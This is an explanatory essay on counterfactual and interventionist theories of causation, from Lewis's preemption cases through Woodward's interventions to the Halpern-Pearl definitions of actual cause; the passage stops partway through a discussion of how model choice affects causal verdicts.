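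Lewis later called quasi-dependence a bad idea and gave five reasons. One is that it can make Billy's throw count as a cause. Suppose the laws allow flying objects to make small random jumps, and the two rocks are exactly alike. Consider the series of events made up of Billy's throw, the flight of his rock until just before it reaches where the bottle was, and the impact of Suzy's rock. This series matches another in which Suzy is absent and Billy's rock makes a small jump just before hitting the bottle. The shattering depends on Billy's throw in the second series, so it quasi-depends on his throw in the first.

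Another reason is what Lewis called *trumping*, a kind of preemption first described by Jonathan Schaffer, in which nothing cuts off the backup process. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the higher rank, so they advance because of the major's order. But for all we know, the process that starts with the sergeant's order also runs to completion, just as it would have if the major had been silent. If so, the advance quasi-depends on the sergeant's order too.

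He also came to doubt that causation is a matter of the process alone. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to hit its target. The bombing depends on the pilot shooting down the enemy plane. If that plane had been about to receive an order to turn back, the bombing would not have depended on the shooting, even though the pilot would have done exactly the same thing. Moreover, no continuous process connects the shooting to the bombing, so there is none to compare with another case.

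### Fragile events

A more obvious answer to late preemption is that the bottle would have shattered slightly later without Suzy's throw, and that this would have been a different shattering. On this view the actual shattering is *fragile*, meaning that it could not have happened at another time or in another way, so it depends on Suzy's throw after all.

Sometimes this is plainly right. If the outlaw Ned Kelly had not been hanged, he would eventually have died a different death. As a general policy, however, it conflicts with how we talk about events. When Lewis postponed a seminar talk from October to December, he regarded it as the same talk. L. A. Paul proposed a correction that leaves the identity of events alone. On her account, one event depends on another if, without the second, the first would have occurred later or not at all. Lewis wanted to count any difference in time or manner,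 so that an event that delays an effect can also be a cause of it.

Both versions count many things as causes that aren't. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the time of death and so counts as a cause of the death. A distant planet's gravity very slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. Lewis replied that we can usually ignore such tiny differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. But Suzy's throw might also make only a tiny difference, if Billy's rock is close behind and nearly identical. Lewis therefore compared the sizes of the differences, and counted Suzy's throw as the cause because it makes a much larger difference than Billy's. This makes causation a matter of degree.

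### Influence

So far we have treated the supposed cause as either occurring or not, but its absence can be understood in more than one way. The closest world without a particular throw might contain an almost identical throw, which would shatter the bottle in almost the same way. Lewis observed that we usually imagine instead that the event is removed from history with nothing like it left behind.

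Lewis's theory of 2000 avoids this choice. An *alteration* of an event is either a version of that event or a similar event in its place, with an exact time and manner. One event *influences* another if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first would have led to differing alterations of the second. One event causes another if a chain of influence runs from the first to the second. Lewis compared this to finding out how a complicated machine works by wiggling one part at a time and watching what else wiggles.

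The theory handles trumping, since the soldiers would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had. It also handles the case of Suzy and Billy, at least at first sight. The bottle would have shattered differently if Suzy had thrown a lighter rock or thrown sooner, but small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Billy could have thrown before Suzy, and the bottle would then have shattered earlier. Lewis has to say that this alteration is too distant to count, but he did not supply a measure of distance. The theory also keeps many of the false causes that came from treating events as fragile. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced the fire, so the theory counts it as a cause of the fire,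 whereas common sense counts it as a cause only of the delay. And since the theory still uses chains, the boulder example is still a counterexample to it.

A cause can also influence an effect without being necessary for it. The rain delayed the fire, but there would have been a fire without it. Whether an effect would have happened at all can depend on how the cause is altered, so the alteration has to be specified. Suppose a woman who is allergic to coconut steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but not if she had bought and eaten the same cake. Schaffer and others therefore include the alternatives in the causal claim, which takes the form "this rather than that caused this rather than that". In this example, stealing the cake rather than leaving with nothing caused her to be ill rather than well, but stealing it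 rather than buying it did not.

### Keeping the plain test

All of these repairs assume that preemption refutes the simple view that causation is counterfactual dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Northcott argued in 2021 that we can still hold this view despite preemption.

The simple view has two advantages. It does not rely on chains, so it does not count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's walking on, and it does not need a measure of distance between alterations. But anyone who holds it has to explain why nearly everybody says that the first assassin caused the dictator's death, even though he would have died without her. Contrasts might help, because her taking aim made a difference to which bullet killed him.

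Preemption is much less of a problem for claims of necessity. The dictator would have died without the first assassin, so the but-for test gives the right result: she was not necessary for his death. But it would be a mistake to conclude that she did nothing to bring it about.

### Causes that only raise the chance

Chance is a problem for the plain test even when there is no backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a dial to the prankster's bomb that sets how many Geiger counter clicks are needed to set it off. Suppose someone turns the dial, raising the chance of an explosion from 5 to 90 per cent, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was surely a cause of the explosion, but the plain test does not count it as one, because the bomb would still have had a 5 per cent chance of going off if no one had turned the dial.

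In 1986 Lewis widened his definition to cover such cases. An event causally depends on another if its chance of occurring would have been much lower without the other. The old definition is the special case in which the chance falls from 1 to 0. The new definition keeps the comparison with what would have happened without the cause, but gives up strict necessity. If most things have some small chance of happening spontaneously, few effects strictly needed their causes.

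However, an event can raise the chance of an effect without causing it. In an example from Lewis, two terrorists put unreliable bombs on planes, one on Flight 13 and the other on Flight 17. Only the bomb on Flight 13 goes off, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb on Flight 17 made that headline more likely, because the newspaper would have printed the same words if that bomb had gone off instead, but it did not cause the headline. Lewis wanted to count only increases in the chance of the series of events that actually caused the headline. He admitted that this explains causation in terms of causation, and that he had no way to avoid the circularity.

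## The interventionist view: what changes when the cause is set from outside

Lewis hoped to explain causation without using causal notions, but could not do so for causes that only raise the chance of their effects. The philosopher James Woodward gave up that aim. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he started from the ordinary idea that if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way changes the second. Much of his theory is about which ways are right.

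Earlier philosophers had answered in terms of human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, explains why free action is not enough. Suppose an experimenter always checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle by hand to match it. Each movement is a free act, and storms still follow low readings, yet the needle doesn't cause the storms. Whether a change is a good test of causation depends on where it comes from and what else it affects.

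### Four conditions on an intervention

Let X be the supposed cause, Y the supposed effect, and I the event that changes X. Roughly, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I fixes the value of X.
2. I overrides X's other causes, so that they no longer affect X.
3. I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
4. I is independent of Y's other causes, meaning those that don't work through X.

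A drug trial can fail to meet any of these conditions. Let X be whether a patient takes the drug and Y whether the patient recovers. The first condition fails if the doctor hands out tablets and the patients throw them away, because the doctor has not fixed X. The second fails if patients take the tablets only when they feel bad enough, because their health still helps to determine X. The third fails if receiving a tablet raises patients' hopes and that hope speeds their recovery, as in the placebo effect. The fourth fails if the doctor gives the drug to the youngest patients, who would have recovered sooner anyway.

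In the last three cases, the patients who took the drug could do better or worse than the others even if the drug did nothing. This is why trials choose at random which patients get the drug and give the others a dummy tablet that looks the same.

Not every experiment has to meet the second condition. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which add a new influence on X without removing the old ones. For example, if researchers give people random amounts of extra income, wages still affect each person's total income, but the extra amount doesn't depend on wages.

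Woodward's four conditions don't require a person to intervene, so a natural event can meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with a different approach, which replaces a variable's equation with a constant. This assumes that we already have the right equations. Woodward's conditions apply to real events, and we can often check them before we know whether X affects Y.

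### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward used interventions to define several kinds of cause. X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else responds as it normally does. The size of the effect is a difference between two outcomes in the same background conditions:

effect = (Y when an intervention sets X to x) − (Y when an intervention sets X to x′)

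X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. X is a *contributing cause* of Y along a route if each variable on the route is a direct cause of the next, and some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold the variables off the route fixed.

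These can come apart when two routes cancel. Suppose a sensor turns on a heater whenever someone opens a window. Let X be 1 if the window is open, Z be 1 if the heater is on, and Y be the temperature of the room:

Z = X

Y = 20 − 2X + 2Z

With the window shut, the room is at 20 degrees. Opening the window cools the room by 2 degrees, but it also turns on the heater, which warms it by 2, so the temperature stays at 20. No intervention on the window alone changes the temperature, so the window is not a total cause of it. But if someone keeps the heater off, opening the window lowers the temperature to 18, so the window is a direct cause.

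To isolate the other route, we need a variable D for the cold air coming in, with D = X and Y = 20 − 2D + 2Z. If someone covers the gap with plastic, D stays at 0, and opening the window turns on the heater and raises the temperature to 22. So the window contributes along both routes. But the window is no longer a direct cause in this larger model, because opening it doesn't change the temperature when D and Z are both held fixed.

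The but-for test correctly shows that the open window was not necessary for the room to be at 20 degrees. But an experimenter who only opened and shut the window would see no change in temperature, and might wrongly conclude that the window has no effect on it. Finding the effect takes two interventions at once. Geneticists do this when they suspect that one group of genes takes over if another fails. They keep the second group inactive while they vary the first.

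The example also shows that whether something counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. In a model that contains only the window and the temperature, the window is not a cause of any kind. As *Interventionism Defended* recounts, Michael Strevens objects that Woodward's account makes causal facts relative to an individual's perspective. Woodward replies, roughly, that X is a cause of Y without qualification if it is a contributing cause relative to some suitable set of variables. X can therefore be a cause of Y even if a smaller set of variables fails to reveal it.

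### Modularity

In the simpler model of the room, Z always equals X, so we could replace the equation for the temperature with Y = 20. The new pair of equations fits every observation of the undisturbed room as well as the old pair. But the old pair predicts that the room would cool to 18 degrees if somebody unplugged the heater while the window was open, whereas the new pair predicts that it would stay at 20.

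Unplugging the heater replaces the equation for Z and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. A set of equations is *modular* if any of them can be replaced without changing the rest. Each equation then describes a separate mechanism. The old pair is modular, but the new pair is not. Unplugging the heater would make its equation Y = 20 false, because that equation was true only while the heater responded to the window.

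Some systems may have no modular description in the variables that interest us. If the heater and the window's motor share a fuse, removing the fuse to stop the heater also stops the window from opening. Unless the experimenter can stop the heater some other way, the claim about the heater can't be tested separately from the claim about the window. In a neural network, software can overwrite one activation and leave every other equation unchanged. That guarantees modularity for activations, but not for concepts that a researcher defines in terms of many activations.

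### How stable a dependence is

Even a correct equation may hold only under certain conditions. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, explains that Woodward judges equations by their invariance, or stability. An equation must keep holding when the values of its own variables change, or it explains nothing. It is also more useful if it holds when the surroundings change, which is a matter of degree. Woodward argues that the search for stable relationships drives science more than the search for laws of nature does, and Hall finds this argument persuasive.

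We can grade claims of necessity in the same way. Suppose a gardener waters a plant through a dry summer and it lives.

| What the plant would have died without | A change that leaves the claim true | A change that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| The gardener's watering | A different watering can | A neighbour who waters when the gardener forgets |
| Watering by anyone | The helpful neighbour | A rainy summer |
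| Water | The neighbour or the rain | Hardly anything |

The first and last claims are equally true of this summer, but the first is true only here and now, while the last is true in nearly all conditions. We learn more from the first about who kept the plant alive, but it gives us little reason to expect the same next year.

An experiment tests a claim only in the setting where it is run. Someone who removes the gardener once and sees the plant die has shown that the gardener was necessary under those conditions. To find out how stable the claim is, they would have to repeat the test with other neighbours and in other weather. Stability also depends on how broadly we describe the cause. The claim that the plant needs water holds in more settings than the claim that it needs the gardener, because a neighbour or rain could also supply the water.

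### What takes the place of the closest world

Lewis worked out what would have happened without an event by looking for the closest possible world in which it does not occur. Woodward's account does not require ranking worlds. As Hall explains, at least to a close approximation, we can set a variable X to its new value in a structural causal model and calculate the result.

The two methods usually agree. Both exclude backtracking, since an intervention cuts X off from its usual causes and Lewis's small miracle has much the same effect. Woodward therefore suggests that Lewis's ranking works as well as it does because it picks out roughly the relationships that would hold under interventions.

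This gives Lewis's policy of keeping the past fixed a justification it had lacked. If we let the air pressure change along with the barometer's needle, we can't distinguish the effects of the needle from those of the pressure, and people who want to control what happens around them need to do so. According to Hall, Woodward thinks this need explains why we have the causal concepts we do, although the relationships they describe don't depend on us. The drawback is that Woodward's account includes the direction of causation in its definition of an intervention, whereas Lewis was trying to explain why causes usually precede their effects.

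The two accounts can also disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* describes a cause that produces an effect both directly and by many indirect routes. Suppose, for example, that a newspaper editor sends the order to print straight to the printers and also to fifty assistants, who each pass it on. On the interventionist account, the paper would still have come out if none of the assistants had passed the order on, because the printers would still have had it from the editor. On Lewis's ranking, it seems the paper would not have come out. Stopping fifty assistants separately takes fifty small miracles, whereas one miracle that keeps the editor from sending the order stops all of them. The world with one miracle is therefore closer to ours, although it matches ours for slightly less time, and in that world nobody prints the paper.

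Woodward's answer is better here because the question is whether the assistants mattered, and removing the editor's order changes something else the printing depended on.

### This value rather than that one

An intervention has to set X to a particular value, so Woodward's measure of an effect always compares two values of X. The choice of values mattered in the toy neural network, where the activation h₁ was actually 3. Setting it to 0 changed the answer, but setting it to 1 did not. The answer therefore depended on h₁ being 3 rather than 0, but not on h₁ being 3 rather than 1.

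"Without X" can therefore cover many alternatives. On the interventionist reading, a claim about what would happen if X were in a certain range is true only if it holds for every value in that range. Lewis's reading is less demanding. Suppose Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's reading, "if X had been between 1 and 3, Y would have been 3" is true, because X is already in that range and no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. The same claim is false on Woodward's interventionist reading, because setting X to 2 would have given a different Y.

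When we don't name an alternative, we often have one in mind, and Hall thinks it is usually a default state. If Suzy had not thrown her rock, she would have been standing there doing nothing, not making a slightly different throw. A simple neuron that can only fire or stay dormant also has an obvious default. The activations in the toy network may have no default, so whoever makes the claim has to choose the alternative and state it.

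### Defining causes in terms of causes

The most common complaint about Woodward's account is that it is circular. It defines causes in terms of interventions, and an intervention is something that causes a change in X and has no causal route to Y except through X.

Woodward replies that the definition isn't circular. To decide whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y, we need to know what causes it and what else it affects, but not whether X causes Y. The account isn't empty either, because it conflicts with other theories. Some philosophers hold that causation requires a continuous physical process that transfers something such as energy. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, no such process connects the forgetting to the death, so on their view the forgetting was not a cause. Woodward's account counts it as a cause because an intervention that made the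 gardener water the plant would have saved it.

This reply concerns meaning, and I think it succeeds on that question, because a definition can be informative without reducing causal notions to something else. In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin accept that circularity does not make the analysis wrong. They object that if every causal judgement requires earlier causal knowledge, it is a mystery how anyone acquires the first piece, and they look for the answer in our experience as agents. In practice, a researcher who assigns a drug by tossing a coin already knows enough about coins to be confident that the toss doesn't affect recovery by some other route. This is a reply about method, and it doesn't explain how people first learned such things.

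Other philosophers have tried to remove the circularity. Hall would start from the complete physical state of the world at the time of the event, change that state only where the event happens, and let the laws of physics determine what follows. This avoids Lewis's miracles, because it doesn't matter how the world came to be in the altered state. Luke Glynn would keep structural causal models but interpret them using Lewis's miracles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward answers that without causal information it is unclear where the miracles should occur.

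Circularity matters less if the theory has a more modest purpose. Woodward (2015) presents it as a contribution to methodology rather than a theory of what causation is. Papineau (2025) wants a more ambitious theory that explains which features of causation make the methods of causal inference work. According to *Metaphysics of Causation*, none of the main accounts, including those based on regularities and counterfactuals, provides a complete reduction of causation.

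### Causes that nobody could change

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can change it. It may even be physically impossible to do so in a way that meets the third condition, because any object massive enough to move the moon would probably also pull on the sea. Woodward replies that an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory, in this case Newton's, lets us work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull alone were different.

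This rules out some causal claims. We have no idea what it would mean to turn a raven into a lizard, so on this account it is at best unclear whether being a raven causes a bird to be black. Woodward would replace the claim with one about the genes and chemical pathways that produce the pigment, which we know how to change. Others think the original claim is obviously true and see this as a defect in the theory.

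Alexander Reutlinger proposed in 2012 that we drop the requirement that an intervention be possible and simply calculate what follows from a different value of X. That would allow the claim about ravens. But an equation that links the moon's pull to the tides also lets us calculate a different pull from different tides, so calculation alone doesn't show which one causes the other. We can tell that the moon's pull is the cause because intervening on it would change the tides, while no intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull.

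Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds two different accounts in Woodward's work of causal claims for which an intervention really is impossible. On the most plausible reading of Woodward's 2003 book, such claims are false, but in a 2008 paper he held that they lack a clear meaning. For example, no one can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, so the claim that every variable causes itself is false on the earlier version, as most philosophers would say, but meaningless on the later one. Marcellesi, in *Interventionism*, argues that the sense in which interventions have to be possible is a flaw that is hard to fix.

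The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that the interventionist account confuses the meaning of a causal claim with one way of testing it. Woodward replies that the account is only about meaning. In his view, researchers can support a causal claim with observations alone, but the claim is still about what would happen under an intervention.

### Changing several things at once

In practice, the harder problem is often that an intervention changes more than intended. In the drug trial, taking a tablet affects the patient's expectations as well as their body. This is a problem of method, because the remedy is a better experiment, such as one that compares the drug with dummy tablets.

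Sometimes we have to make a causal claim more precise before a better experiment can help. People can lose weight by eating less, exercising or falling ill, and these affect lifespan differently. The question of whether obesity shortens life therefore has no single answer until the claim specifies the intervention that would change people's weight.

Baumgartner describes a case where no intervention seems to work. Suppose a decision depends on a brain state, so that the decision can't change unless the brain state does, but the two are not identical. The brain state also has physical effects, such as the movement of an arm. Any change to the decision then alters another cause of the movement, which the third and fourth conditions forbid. The decision therefore does not cause the movement on the 2003 version, and the claim that it does has no clear meaning on the 2008 version.

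An interventionist could reply that the decision consists in the brain state, which is therefore not a separate influence that the experimenter should have held constant. But this reply requires an exception to the definition, which treats all other causes of the effect alike. It also means that no experiment could test the decision's contribution separately from the brain state's. The same difficulty can arise whenever someone describes a system at two levels and asks which level causes the effect.

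## What must be held fixed: contingencies in definitions of actual cause

In the room with the sensor, opening the window changed the temperature only when someone kept the heater off. We can test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter in the same way, by holding part of the situation fixed, taking away her throw, and seeing whether the bottle still shatters. The hard part is deciding what we may hold fixed, because some choices would make Billy's throw count as a cause too.

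### Testing one route at a time

In 2001 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used this procedure to define causation between particular events, and Woodward treated cases like Suzy's in roughly the same way. A *route* is a series of variables in a structural causal model, each of which appears in the equation for the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock called a route *active* if its last variable depends on its first when we hold fixed, at their actual values, all variables that lie between the two but not on the route. One event causes another if an active route leads from the first to the second.

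The rock-throwing case needs five variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws.
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle.
- BH: Billy's rock hits the intact bottle.
- BS: the bottle shatters.

The context makes ST and BT both 1. The other equations are:

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Billy's rock hits the intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit it.

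| What we change | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw, and SH stays at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we take away only Suzy's throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle. If we also freeze BH (whether Billy's rock hits the bottle) at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives. The route from Suzy's throw through her rock's impact to the shattering is therefore active, and her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, and freezing variables at their actual values never makes the shattering depend on his throw.

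This resembles Lewis's quasi-dependence, but Lewis compared the actual case with one in which Billy was absent. Hitchcock keeps Billy in the case and asks what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit.

Testing one route at a time can miss obvious causes. Halpern shows this with an abstract example, which a doorbell can illustrate. Suppose the button rings one bell upstairs and another downstairs, and the dog barks if either rings. The dog would not have barked if nobody had pressed the button, so pressing it was a but-for cause. But to test the route through the upstairs bell, we must keep the downstairs bell ringing, and the dog then barks even if nobody presses the button. The downstairs route fails in the same way, so neither route is active and Hitchcock's definition does not count pressing the button as a cause.

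### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Halpern and Pearl's definition avoids this problem because it does not refer to routes. We may hold any set of other variables fixed, or none. A setting of one or more variables, X = x, is an *actual cause* of an effect E, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and E both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a contingency under which E depends on X = x.
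- **AC3:** No smaller part of X = x meets AC2.

AC3 removes anything superfluous from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 does most of the work. A *contingency* consists of other variables W held at stated values w while we change the candidate cause. For some alternative value x′ of X, the following must be true:

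if we set X to x′ and hold W at w, then E does not happen.

W, w and x′ together are the *witness* that X = x is a cause. The definition has had three versions, which differ in the values w may take and in what else AC2 requires.

| Version | Values allowed in the contingency | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | With X at x and W at w, E must happen even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values |
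| Updated (2005) | Any | The same, and E must also happen if we impose only part of the contingency |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | None |

Under the original version, we can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy does not throw, since the bottle then shatters if and only if she throws. But if we instead suppose that Suzy does not throw, the shattering depends on Billy. The further requirement keeps this from making his throw a cause, because the bottle must still shatter when we return BH to its actual value of 0. With ST and BH both at 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

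The updated version responds to a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, in which a man loads a gun that nobody fires and another man shoots and kills a prisoner. The original version counts the loading as a cause because the prisoner's death depends on it under the contingency that the loaded gun is fired and the other man does not shoot. The updated version also requires that the prisoner still die, given the loading, when only part of that contingency is imposed. If the other man does not shoot and the loaded gun stays unfired, as it actually did, the prisoner lives, so the updated version does not count the loading as a cause.

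People defend the verdict about Suzy by pointing out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Halpern's modified version builds on this defense by allowing a contingency to contain only facts about what actually happened. The further requirement is then unnecessary, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. The modified version also doesn't count the loaded gun as a cause, because no set of actual facts, held fixed, makes the death depend on it.

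All three versions count every but-for cause as an actual cause, since the contingency set can be empty. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version, the strictest of the three, is also a cause under the other two.

### Two sufficient causes at once

In the forest example, lightning (L) and a match (M) are both present, and either is enough to start the fire (F), so F = max(L, M). The original and updated versions let us set M to 0. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the match. Hitchcock also allowed for such cases by adding a weaker kind of active route, for which we may hold other variables fixed at values they did not actually have.

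The modified version gives a different answer because it lets us hold M only at its actual value of 1, and then the forest burns with or without lightning. Lightning alone is therefore not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is the match. Preventing the fire requires setting both L and M to 0, so the cause is the lightning and the match together. Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*.

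This distinguishes the forest that needs only one fire to burn from the forest that needs two, where each fire is a cause in its own right. But it doesn't fit how people talk about overdetermination, or Wright's NESS test, which counts each fire as a cause. Beckers reports that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as what people ordinarily mean by "cause". That brings the definition closer to ordinary talk and the NESS test, but it also counts some things as causes that seemingly shouldn't be, as a case involving an antidote will show.

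### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose a committee of eleven passes a motion by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was necessary, but each would have been if enough other members had voted differently. Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a measure in 2004. As Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, state it:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

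Here k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change from their actual values to make the outcome depend on the candidate cause.

| Vote | Changes needed before one supporter's vote decides (k) | Responsibility of each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |

After an 11–0 vote, five other supporters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before each remaining supporter's vote decided the result. After a 6–5 vote, each of the six supporters was already a but-for cause. These numbers add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of the blame. One person's vote can be necessary without making anyone else's less necessary.

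Measuring responsibility by counting changes ignores how unusual the changes or the circumstances are. Urbaniak and colleagues compare two people who each start a fire at a petrol station by dropping a lit match. One is standing by the pump. The other is two hundred feet away, and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. Each match was necessary for its fire, so each person has a responsibility of 1, but the second person seems less responsible.

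Their own measure averages over many contingencies and gives more weight to the likely ones, instead of testing whether a suitable one exists. It also avoids an exhaustive search, which becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. But someone has to choose the weights, and sampling can miss a rare contingency that matters. The squirrel case is persuasive about blame but less so about necessity, because the distant fire would certainly not have started without the match.

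### Is it still a necessary condition?

An event like Suzy's throw is necessary only under a contingency. This raises the question of whether it is a necessary condition at all.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes an actual cause as a but-for cause conditional on some further fact. This gives a reason to count an actual cause as necessary, since every claim about a particular case takes some facts for granted. The struck match was necessary for its fire only because there was no other flame nearby, but it was still necessary. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and that fact can be taken for granted in the same way.

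Halpern and Pass also describe a case where we have good reason to hold fixed something the cause affects. A person's gender may affect a loan decision through their salary and through how reliable the lender thinks they are. Someone might find it acceptable for lenders to consider salary but not this impression of reliability. To isolate the effect through salary, we change the person's gender in the model while keeping the impression fixed.

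The modified version matches one of Beckers's twelve definitions, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. This adds some formal support. The original and updated versions match none of the twelve.

The reason for saying no is that removing the event would have changed some of the frozen facts. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle, whereas there would have been no other flame nearby even without the match. Freezing a variable at its actual value matters only if removing the cause would have changed that variable. So whenever an event fails the but-for test but passes the modified test, the contingency must include something the event affected. Freezing it blocks some of the consequences of removing the event, but the test for being necessary in the circumstances requires letting all of them follow.

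A case from Urbaniak and colleagues shows what is at stake. A bank checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. With G = 1 for a male applicant, C = 1 for good credit, K = 1 for failing a credit check and L = 1 for getting the loan, the bank's policy is:

K = G and not C

L = G and not K

All four variables are actually 0. If Alice had been a man, she would have failed the check and still been refused. If she had had good credit, the bank would still have refused her without looking at it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold K fixed at 0, changing G to 1 gets her the loan, so her gender was an actual cause. Her credit was not, since changing it makes no difference while G is 0.

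Alice's gender clearly had something to do with the decision, even though she would not have got the loan if she had been a man. Her gender was not necessary in the circumstances for the refusal, but it was necessary given that she did not fail a credit check. The first claim is the one to use when asking whether changing one thing would have changed the outcome. The second is about how the outcome came about, and anyone who makes it should state the condition.

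### What a complete claim includes

A claim that an event was necessary under a contingency is complete only if it states four things:

1. **The contrast.** What happens instead of the supposed cause?
2. **The frozen variables.** Which other parts of the situation stay fixed?
3. **Their values.** Does each keep its actual value or take another one?
4. **The reason for freezing them.** Why may we hold these fixed and let the rest change?

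A complete claim about Suzy would be that if she had stood still instead of throwing, and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived. We hold Billy's rock not hitting fixed because it did not actually hit, and we are asking which throw broke the bottle.

Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which alternative it is compared with, even when nothing else is held fixed. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, running away was a cause, because he could have prevented the explosion by entering the right code. Under one form of Halpern and Pass's definition, the comparison is with what he would have entered if he had stayed, so running away was a cause only if he knew the code. This seems the better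 answer for 100 digits. If the code has only one digit, they suggest, the modified definition arguably gives the better answer.

The reason for freezing is the easiest item to leave out, because many methods determine in advance what is frozen. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, observe that Lewis's theory and structural causal models both keep the imagined situation as similar as possible to the actual one. In their framework, the modeler specifies how much the two situations share, from nothing to everything. This makes the choice explicit but doesn't justify it.

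### Too many contingencies

The main objection to the original and updated versions is that they allow contingencies with no bearing on what happened. In one of Hitchcock's cases, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who does not know this, puts in an antidote, and the man survives. His survival depends on the antidote under the contingency that the assassin poisons the coffee. Both versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, although there was no poison to counteract.

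Jonathan Livengood gives a stranger example about an election. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated versions, the 17 votes for A were causes of A's victory and the 2 for B were not. Now add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. We can suppose that eight of A's supporters vote for C instead, which leaves A with 9 votes and C with 8. If one of B's supporters then also voted for C, A and C would tie. Adding C to the ballot therefore makes the votes for B causes of A's victory, even though nobody actually votes for C.

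The modified version avoids both results, since the assassin used no poison and nobody voted for C. But restricting contingencies to true facts is not enough by itself. Halpern and Pass show this when they generalise the definition beyond structural causal models. On their account, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

- A and B are both true.
- There is a true statement C such that, if C had been true and A false, B would have been false.
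- No weaker statement than A would do in its place.

This works with any theory of which counterfactual statements are true, including Lewis's. It also applies to causes that the earlier definition cannot handle, such as "either Suzy or Billy threw" or a person's beliefs. But it needs a limit on which statements may serve as C. Let C be "A is true or B is false", which is true whenever A is true. If A were false and C still true, B would have to be false by logic alone. So without a limit, any truth could be made to depend on any other, whatever the two were about.

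Holding a true "or" statement fixed can wrongly make an event count as a cause. For example, it is true that either Suzy's rock or Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. In Halpern and Pass's treatment of structural models, we can keep that statement true by supposing that neither rock hit. The bottle then survives if Billy does not throw, so his throw counts as a cause. Halpern and Pass therefore restrict which statements can serve as C. If C can only list the actual values of variables in a structural model, their definition gives the same results as Halpern's.

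The choice of C also determines whether the definition allows backtracking. Suppose that in the closest situation where Billy does not throw, some earlier event has kept both children from throwing. The bottle would then have survived, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Including the actual context in C removes this result. Halpern and Pass see this flexibility as an advantage because people sometimes backtrack when they reason about causes. But claims of necessity then need caution, since two people can use the same definition and disagree only because one has held the past fixed.

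### Verdicts that depend on the model

A contingency can contain only variables in the model, so adding a variable can create a cause. In an example from Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Most people say that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. Halpern considers three ways to model the story.

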